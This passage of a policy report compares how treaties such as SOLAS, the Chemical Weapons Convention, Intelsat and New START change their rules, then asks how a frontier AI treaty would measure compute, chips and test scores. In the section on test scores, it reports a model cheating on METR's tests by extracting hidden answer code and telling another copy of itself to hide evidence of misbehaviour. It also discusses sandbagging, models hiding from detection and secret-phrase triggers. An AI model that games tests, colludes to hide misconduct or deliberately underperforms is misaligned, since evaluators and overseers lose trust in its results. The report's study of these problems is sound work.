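Under tacit acceptance, a state that objects to an amendment does not have to apply it. But the state must object to avoid the new rule, and its shipowners may not want it to if foreign ports and insurers expect the new standard. States that later join the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* cannot opt out of earlier amendments, because they accept the text as already amended.

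The procedure has made SOLAS one of the most frequently amended treaties, with 58 amendments to the convention by the early 2020s and about twice as many to its codes. But it applies only to the technical chapters. Changes to the articles or to the general provisions in Chapter I bind only the states that accept them, according to the convention text reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*.

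Governments' silence counts as acceptance only once the committee has adopted an amendment, so opponents of a controversial rule concentrate on preventing adoption. Since 2025 they have done this with a proposed charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The charge would amend MARPOL, the IMO's pollution treaty, which has a similar tacit procedure. Governments approved a draft in April 2025. That October, after the United States had threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, they voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone adoption for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption would have needed two thirds.

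Opponents also attacked the procedure. Reporter.gr's *Αναβολή ενός έτους για τη νέα ναυτιλιακή συμφωνία του ΙΜΟ* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted each state to accept the rules explicitly, while the European Union defended tacit acceptance. Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, of which 45 favour an amendment, 15 oppose it and 30 do nothing. Under a tacit acceptance rule that lets a third of the parties (30) block an amendment by objecting, it takes effect. Under an explicit acceptance rule that requires two thirds (60) to accept, it fails. In February 2026 an American official warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026).

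In December 2026 the committee again put off a decision, ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties supported the original plan, but the meeting approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. The committee cannot now adopt the rules before 2027, and they would take effect 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

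The tonnage test could give opponents another chance to block an amendment after its adoption. It counts ships where their owners register them, which is often far from where the owners live. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reports that the American government named Liberia and Panama among the partners that had backed its efforts to have competing proposals examined. If Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and a few others objected, they could stop an amendment that most states had supported. A shipowner unhappy with their decision could register elsewhere, but only after it was made.

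### Technical changes to a weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an even faster route for changing parts of its annexes. A single negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment, but Article XV has a separate procedure for administrative and technical changes and for all changes to the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal, so changing the lists affects inspections more than the basic ban.

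The procedure has four steps:

1. A state proposes a change, and the head of the treaty's secretariat evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. All the parties have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt the change or reject it.
4. If even one party objects, the full conference of the parties decides at its next session. It tries for consensus but can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority.

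An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after official notice. A single state can delay a change and force a debate, but cannot veto it. If nobody objects, the process takes about a year.

The parties first used this procedure for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that hospitals and laboratories need in tiny amounts. The original rules required 30 days' notice before each international transfer, even of a diagnostic kit. Canada proposed relaxing the requirement, no state insisted that the conference decide, and the change took effect in October 1999.

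A harder case followed the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury in 2018. The poison was one of the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that were not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of them that October, and the Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia made a rival proposal, which the Council did not support. Russia objected to the joint proposal, which sent the matter to the conference. After the two sides negotiated, Russia dropped part of its proposal, and in November the conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of Russia's by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal.

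Russia's objection delayed the change and gave Russia some influence over the result, but it could not keep the old list in force. If the parties had needed unanimity from the start, Russia might have demanded more. But Russia denied responsibility for the poisoning and had no respectable reason to defend leaving Novichoks off the list, so the case does not show how well the procedure would work against a state defending something valuable.

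Parties are most likely to disagree over whether a change is technical. One government may see a new inspection method as an administrative detail, while another sees it as a threat to its industrial secrets. The drafters anticipated part of this problem and excluded from the fast route the rules on challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice at another party's sites.

### Voting shares that follow use

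Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide satellite network, eventually used a formula to make changes without every member's consent, but its original arrangement was much more rigid. When its members set up the system in 1964, they divided investment and votes according to forecasts of international telephone and other traffic for 1968. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, received 61 percent. Later members could together take no more than 17 percent, which would shrink all existing shares in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent, however much traffic other countries sent.

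Comsat could block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed partners with another 12.5 percent of the votes. European governments accepted these terms because only the United States then had a working system to offer. But they insisted that the agreement be provisional, with talks on a permanent one to begin within five years.

The permanent agreement, signed in 1971 and in effect from 1973, based each member's investment on its actual use of the satellites and recalculated it every year. A member that accounted for 10 percent of use had to provide about 10 percent of the capital and received about 10 percent of the return. Governors on the board had votes in proportion to investment, but none could cast more than 40 percent of the total. The other governors shared any excess equally.

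On important questions, the board could approve a proposal with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. A member with 40 percent of the votes could alone defeat a proposal under the first rule but not the second. To be sure of blocking a decision, it needed three other governors on its side.

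As other countries built ground stations and made more calls, the American share fell from 61 percent in 1964 to roughly 40 percent when the permanent agreement took effect. It was about a quarter in the 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. After 1973 no one had to ask the United States to give up votes, whereas every change in IMF quotas still needs 85 percent of the votes. But the United States first had to agree to the formula, and its majority ended because it accepted a new treaty in 1971, partly to keep European governments from building a rival system.

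If a treaty sets shares by formula, the parties argue about the formula's inputs instead of the shares. If the cod quotas followed fleet size, Arden and Brea would argue about whether to count boats, tonnage or engine power rather than about the 70 percent figure. Arden might also keep rusting boats in harbour to hold on to its quota.

International calls counted towards votes in Intelsat, but most domestic use of its satellites counted only towards investment. A large country that leased capacity for domestic television could therefore have a larger share of the investment than of the votes. Governments could also influence the traffic. For years, American regulators told telephone companies how to divide overseas calls between satellites and undersea cables, and each call they moved to a satellite slightly increased the American share.

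The formula also could not limit members' power outside the organisation. By the 1990s private American satellite companies wanted Intelsat to lose its treaty privileges. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. It privatised in 2001. By then the United States had far too few votes to order the change, but its market was too valuable for the other members to ignore.

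### Expiry

A sunset clause makes the old rule lapse unless the parties renew it. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its term was ten years from February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years.

The first deadline gave both sides a chance to bargain. Boockmann and Thurner describe how a party can demand changes by threatening not to renew a treaty when its fixed term ends. The Trump administration did this in 2020, when it asked for a freeze on all warheads, including those the treaty did not cover, and pressed for China to join arms control talks. The two governments could not agree on the details. Joe Biden accepted a five-year extension without new terms after taking office in January 2021, and the parties completed it two days before the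 treaty would have ended.

New START could not be extended a second time. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sharing data, though it promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

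Expiry helps whichever party wants to leave a treaty, because that party only has to wait. To withdraw from the ABM Treaty, George W. Bush had to give notice, explain his reasons and take the blame. No one had to do this when New START expired in 2026. Some American officials wanted more freedom because China, which New START did not limit, had built up to about 600 warheads and was adding more. For them, the sunset clause removed a two-party limit that no longer suited a rivalry among three states.

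But expiry can also remove limits that both sides would prefer to keep. Putin's offer and Trump's reply suggest that each saw some value in the limits. To renew them, the two sides still had to agree on a text while arguing over Ukraine, missile defence and inspections. If the limits had continued by default, the same lack of agreement would have left them in place.

Russia probably had more to lose from an unlimited competition, since the American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates. Equal ceilings therefore favored Russia, as the naval ratio had favored Japan. But under a sunset clause, the weaker party can keep such favorable terms only if the stronger party agrees to renew them.

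A known end date also affects behaviour before it arrives. Both countries had stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so each had reason to prepare for that date. Some published drafts of frontier AI agreements borrow from these older designs, and Finke raises a similar problem with putting a time limit on such an agreement. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months getting ready for a larger effort. Everyone with a stake in the renewal decision also knows when to lobby.

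### What each design does when the parties disagree

| Design | Default outcome | Who can block | Speed | What is left to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Existing limits continue | More than a third of the votes, or half of either group | About six months after notice | Which chemicals to list |
| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | An adopted amendment takes effect | More than a third of the votes at adoption; later, more than a third of the parties or half of world tonnage | Usually about two years | Whether to adopt, and how to count fleets |
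| Technical change (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The Council's recommendation stands | One party can delay; more than a third of the votes can block at the conference | About a year without objections | Whether a change is technical |
| Automatic formula (Intelsat) | Shares change each year | Nobody, unless members amend the formula | Yearly | What counts as use |
| Sunset (New START) | The limits end | Either party can block renewal | On the set date | Whether to renew, and at what price |

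Only Intelsat's formula reduced a leader's share year after year without a new decision. A sunset clause also removes an old advantage, but it ends the rest of the treaty too. Under the other three designs, a change first needs a majority or a recommendation, so a declining state with enough support can still keep the old rule.

### The case for rigid rules

A state that fears losing a future vote may decline to join a treaty, or may join but avoid irreversible investments. Boockmann and Thurner illustrate this problem with two treaties on oil pollution. A 1954 convention limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea but let owners choose how to comply. Its successor, MARPOL, required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. If the rules changed, an owner could reverse a change in operating practices but could not recover the money spent on extra tanks.

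They argue that majority voting may make this problem worse, because a party threatening to leave can play different groups of members off against one another. Even without such threats, a state that has spent heavily on compliance may be outvoted.

SOLAS is some evidence that drafters can manage this risk. The treaty often requires expensive equipment and is easy to amend, yet it covers almost all of the world's merchant tonnage. One reason is that many amendments apply only to ships built after a set date, so owners do not have to rebuild existing ships. These exemptions act as a grandfather clause that makes the flexible amendment rule tolerable. They work because ships wear out, so the exemptions eventually expire.

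The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, as adopted in 1982, called for a conference to review its seabed mining rules 15 years after commercial production began. If the conference could not agree within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt and ratify changes that would bind everyone. In January 1982, President Reagan had announced that he would not accept a treaty whose amendments could bind the United States without its approval, including the Senate's consent. He also objected to limits on production and to the compulsory transfer of mining technology.

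In 1994 governments negotiated a second agreement that set aside the three-quarters rule and most of the other provisions that industrialised countries disliked. Germany joined the convention that year and the United Kingdom joined in 1997. The US Senate has still not approved it, partly because some senators oppose any international authority over the seabed, even one whose rules are hard to change.

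## What would a frontier AI agreement measure, and why would the results be disputed?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could keep adjusting its limits because they agreed to measure CFCs in tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. Governments have no comparable unit for AI. A frontier AI agreement could limit training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), the chips that perform those operations, or the electricity those chips use. It could also restrict models that score above a set level on tests. Its rules on votes or allowances might also depend on how many months one state trails another in AI.

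### Training compute

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, although the cut-offs differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute also comes from physical chips that few companies can make, so outsiders can detect and count it more easily than ideas.

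An inspector who knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, can estimate the compute. Suppose 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second run at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

Researchers disagree about which operations should count. Some would count only those used in initial training, while others would add those used in fine-tuning and in answering questions. Many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so a cap on training alone leaves out part of their capability, just as the naval treaties left fuel out of a ship's tonnage. A state with more chips could run more copies of its model, for longer, than a rival whose model was trained with the same compute.

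A developer could evade a cap by reporting too few chips or by dividing one training run among several sites. It could also use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but the cap may not count the compute used to train the stronger model. This helps any state that can still use a model trained before the cap took effect.

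A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C allows as much capability as a cap of C × g^t would have allowed at the start. The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP over three years. Its last column gives the cap that would be needed after three years to hold capability to what 10^24 FLOP allowed at the start.

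| Yearly improvement | What the fixed cap is worth after three years (FLOP) | Cap needed to stand still (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

All three rates lie within published estimates, but after three years the lowest would divide the cap by 27 and the highest by 4,096, about 150 times as much. Governments that agreed to keep the cap equally strict could therefore still disagree about how far to lower it. The calculation also assumes that methods improve steadily and help small and large runs equally, which may not be true. A cap might slow progress, because researchers could no longer test ideas on the largest runs.

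Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. If lowering a threshold required every party's consent, the state whose methods were improving fastest would have reason to refuse.

The parties could also try to slow the improvement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a cap with a ban on research that would help bring about an AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Suppose such a ban cut the yearly improvement from 6-fold to 1.5-fold. After three years, the cap would be equivalent to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.2 × 10^26. But inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on, partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and a few people with a new idea leave much less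 evidence than a data centre does.

An equal cap takes the most from the state with the most chips, currently the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies would lose less ground than many people expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. The advantage would then shift towards whichever state had better unpublished methods, which inspectors could not count.

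### Chips and electricity

The number of chips a state has indicates how much AI it could train and run. Counting them would be the closest equivalent to the old counts of battleships and tanks. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through supply-chain records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power monitoring and short-notice inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then still have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

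This works best for very large projects. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example would draw 1.5 megawatts if each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. A one-gigawatt data centre draws almost 700 times as much and is far harder to hide. If methods improved 3-fold a year for three years, 37 of the same chips could match the original run in a month, and inspectors would be looking for a few racks of equipment. Better methods would therefore make a low compute cap both more necessary and harder to enforce.

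A state could smuggle chips, rent computing power in a country outside the agreement or place chips in an ordinary data centre. It could also build faster than inspectors expect. Finke cites one frontier data centre that took about four months to build and a plan to build a gigawatt-scale one in 12 months, so a yearly count could miss an entire project.

The choice of unit would also affect which states benefit. If the parties counted chips, a state with the fastest chips would get the most computing power from its allowance, much as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces favoured states with the newest tanks. A limit in megawatts would favour the state with the most efficient chips. The parties could count operations per second instead, but they would have to agree on the numerical precision, because many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. They would also have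 to choose between equal ceilings, which would favour states that have few chips now, and ceilings in proportion to existing stocks, which would favour the United States.

### Test scores

Governments care about compute mainly because it gives some indication of what a model can do. Tests measure this more directly, but their results depend heavily on how the tester runs them.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

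| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR relied on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. A treaty that counted cheating as failure could understate the danger, because a model that breaks into a test has shown a skill that worries governments, even though it has not done the task.

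Test results can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between steps. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for a later OpenAI model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness, 34 points above its best result with the first.

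OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3 percent with reasoning retained and old messages summarised. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that its products use, while ARC Prize wants to test every company's model through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

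ARC Prize's standard harness is better for comparing different countries' models. But a treaty that banned models above some level of ability would need the harness that got the most out of each model, because a violator would use it. People can easily confuse scores from the two. According to TNW, which had made the same mistake, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent used figures from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

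An independent tester also needs the developer's help. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a special version of the model, but OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve METR's report. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on private information. A Chinese inspector would want at least as much access, and an American company would have more reason to refuse it.

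Developers can train for well-known tests and publish only their best results. Secret tests make this harder, but a government that fails one has to trust the examiner. Tests therefore favour the state that writes them and companies whose products resemble the test conditions.

### How far China is behind

Several organisations use test scores to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models. The most detailed estimates come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of a correct answer rises with θᵢ − δⱼ and is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then checks when American models first reached the ability of a new Chinese model.

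In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones. On one of the non-public tests, in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three mathematics tests, the two models scored within three points of each other. The choice of subjects therefore explains much of the disagreement. CAISI weights five fields equally, and giving mathematics more weight would have narrowed the gap.

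On CAISI's scale, the American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI's report soon drew criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda and noted that an independent index showed a fairly constant gap, not the widening one in CAISI's chart. The suspicion is understandable, since NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as central to efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and its later results for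 another Chinese model were less favorable to the United States. Even if CAISI measures carefully, a rival could still reject it as a treaty inspector because it is a government agency.

That later evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that a Chinese model released in June matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking and other cyber tasks. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Its developer placed it between two newer American models on coding, but it did significantly worse than the February model on CAISI's private software test.

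The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the best open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download, trailed closed frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had just taken first place on a popular coding leaderboard.

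Kimi K3 looked much weaker in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while those models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on those 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the others. The leaderboard ranked a different skill, so neither result refutes it.

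The reports diverged further in the autumn. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It had compared the best Chinese score on a set of tests called LiveBench, 81.1, with the best American score, 83.4. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the same figure four days later. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might be falling up to nine months behind, as their developers struggled with export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

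| Estimate in 2026 | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI reads them | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Open-weight Chinese models with closed frontier models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
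| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | Best LiveBench scores | 3 percent |
| Ahmed, November | Chinese models with American competitors | Up to 9 months |

These figures could nearly all be right, because they cover different models and skills and use different units. A percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the top of a test, even if one is still far better at harder work. A gap in months depends on how fast the leader was improving, so an eight-month gap can mean a small difference in ability one year and a large one the next.

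None of these estimates shows how the gap would change under the agreement, which is what the parties would most want to know. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. The post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes a related distinction between capability that China produces itself and capability it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Which number counts as China's real position depends on whether the treaty would leave those channels open.

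A single measure of the gap might favour either side, because governments can use the same number for opposite purposes. An American official can cite a large lead as grounds for better terms, or a small one as a reason not to accept limits at all. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the second argument after Kimi K3's release. Better tests would not settle such disputes. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it slowed down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China influences policy more than benchmarks do.

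### Capability that testers cannot see

All of these comparisons rely on models that testers can obtain. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and run them on its own servers, but a Chinese agency cannot do the same with closed American models. A company may also keep its best model for internal use. If an American company is seven months ahead and starts holding each new model back for six months, while its Chinese rival releases at once, the public gap falls to one month even though the real gap is still seven.

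Whether a state hides its strength depends on what the treaty rewards. DeepSeek had commercial reasons to publish the tests it did well on. If a high score brought inspections or a lower compute allowance, China's government would have reason to prefer a low one. A secret model can also be harder to find than the soldiers whose numbers were disputed at the Vienna troop talks, because it can be a set of files.

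Testers can also underestimate a model they have access to. The public versions of American models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so UK AISI and CAISI tested them with some of those safeguards switched off. An inspector with only the public version might mistake a model's refusal for inability. A developer could even train a model to answer badly unless a prompt contained a secret phrase.

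A model might even sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, without anyone telling it to. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol did this, and the model's cheating raised its performance. But METR saw it reason extensively about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Recognising a test is one of the abilities a model would need to fail it on purpose. METR found the overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because people had caught it, but warned that a successor that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection.

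This weakens a common defence of testing. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But failing the test suggests safety only if the model was trying and the testers used it well.

### Where measurement is firm enough for a treaty

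| Measure | Firm enough to | Too uncertain to |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Limit large data centres that inspectors can visit | Rule out small hidden clusters |
| Training compute | Limit runs at monitored sites | Keep capability constant for several years |
| Test scores | Trigger an inspection after a high score | Clear a model after a low score |
| Gap in months | Inform negotiators about a broad trend | Set votes, allowances or ranks |

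Even for the more reliable uses of these measurements, the parties would have to agree in advance on which chips and operations count. They would also have to settle which test harness to use and how to treat cheating before anyone saw a score.

Finke observes that conditions that are easy to verify usually capture the real level of risk less well. He would give accuracy more weight than ease of verification in deciding when to relax an agreement's limits. The history of arms treaties suggests the opposite priority for the limits themselves. The tank count in the 1990 treaty was a poor measure of military strength, but it led to large cuts partly because inspectors could check it.

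## What do AI treaty drafts say about who may change the rules?

By early December 2026, no binding treaty limited frontier AI, so governments had not yet needed to choose a unit for such limits or decide who could change them. The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, researchers had drafted complete treaties, and European governments had written amendment rules into two legal texts that cover AI more broadly.

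### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026. The official dialogue lapsed for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), but Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one.

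In September the two governments announced that dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the channel was still not working, and senior officials relied on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

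Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

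The two governments may therefore understand the agreement differently. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Neither the September announcement nor the November understanding limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*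 (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

An unwritten understanding has no amendment rule and no notice period. Either government can reinterpret it or drop it, and neither has a text it can cite to defend an old advantage.

Scher and colleagues outline a hypothetical six-stage route from such contacts to a treaty. Secure channels between American and Chinese officials come in the second stage, and negotiations on training limits in the third.

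### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

The treaty's main decision-making body is an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when all Council members agree to it. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. If 100 states joined, the United States and China could rewrite the treaty for the other 98, and either could block a change that the other 99 wanted. Adding a third Council member would need the consent of both.

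This arrangement differs sharply from the Vienna Convention's default, under which an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues defend it as realistic, writing that power over the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They also want few vetoes so that the Council can respond quickly. They compare the Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that board is much larger and normally decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are a closer parallel.

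The treaty's technical body can change the compute thresholds without an amendment. But under Article III, "each member of the Executive Council has veto power" over its decisions, so the United States or China could block a change alone. The technical body's head can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which any one member can prevent.

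Suppose researchers find a much more efficient way to train models, and the head of the technical body lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. If China approves and the United States does not, the cap returns to 10^24 at the end of the month. The draft leaves it unclear whether the United States could use its general veto to restore the old cap sooner, or whether the head of the technical body could reissue the order in April.

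Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus makes the treaty "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". A company that persuaded one government to seek a higher cap would still have to win over the other. But the same rule also makes the limits hard to tighten. A fixed cap weakens as training methods improve, so a government that wants weaker limits can get them by vetoing every proposal to lower the cap. The draft's ban on certain AI research should slow this weakening, but the Council's members can also veto changes to what the ban covers.

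The draft gives the United States and China some other privileges by name. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, in any country, needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. A French company could therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model. The technical body must also pass all the information it collects to those two governments. If India were admitted to the Council, it would still need a further amendment, accepted by both founders, to gain either of these rights.

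### Old models and the price of leaving

The MIRI draft lets developers keep using models they trained before the treaty took effect, however much compute those models required. Developers could also train these models further, using at most 10^23 FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's cap for new models. One of them, China's DeepSeek-R1, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would remain legal, but nobody could train a new model on that scale.

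Scher and colleagues exempt old models mainly because governments cannot recall the many models that anyone has been able to download. But the exemption is in effect a grandfather clause for every old closed model too. Under Article XIII, no party gains access to another's models without the owner's permission.

The cut-off date would be the day the treaty entered into force. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off, it would fall after the negotiations ended, so developers would have a strong reason to finish their largest training runs before it. An earlier date would remove that incentive but require inspectors to establish when developers had trained each model.

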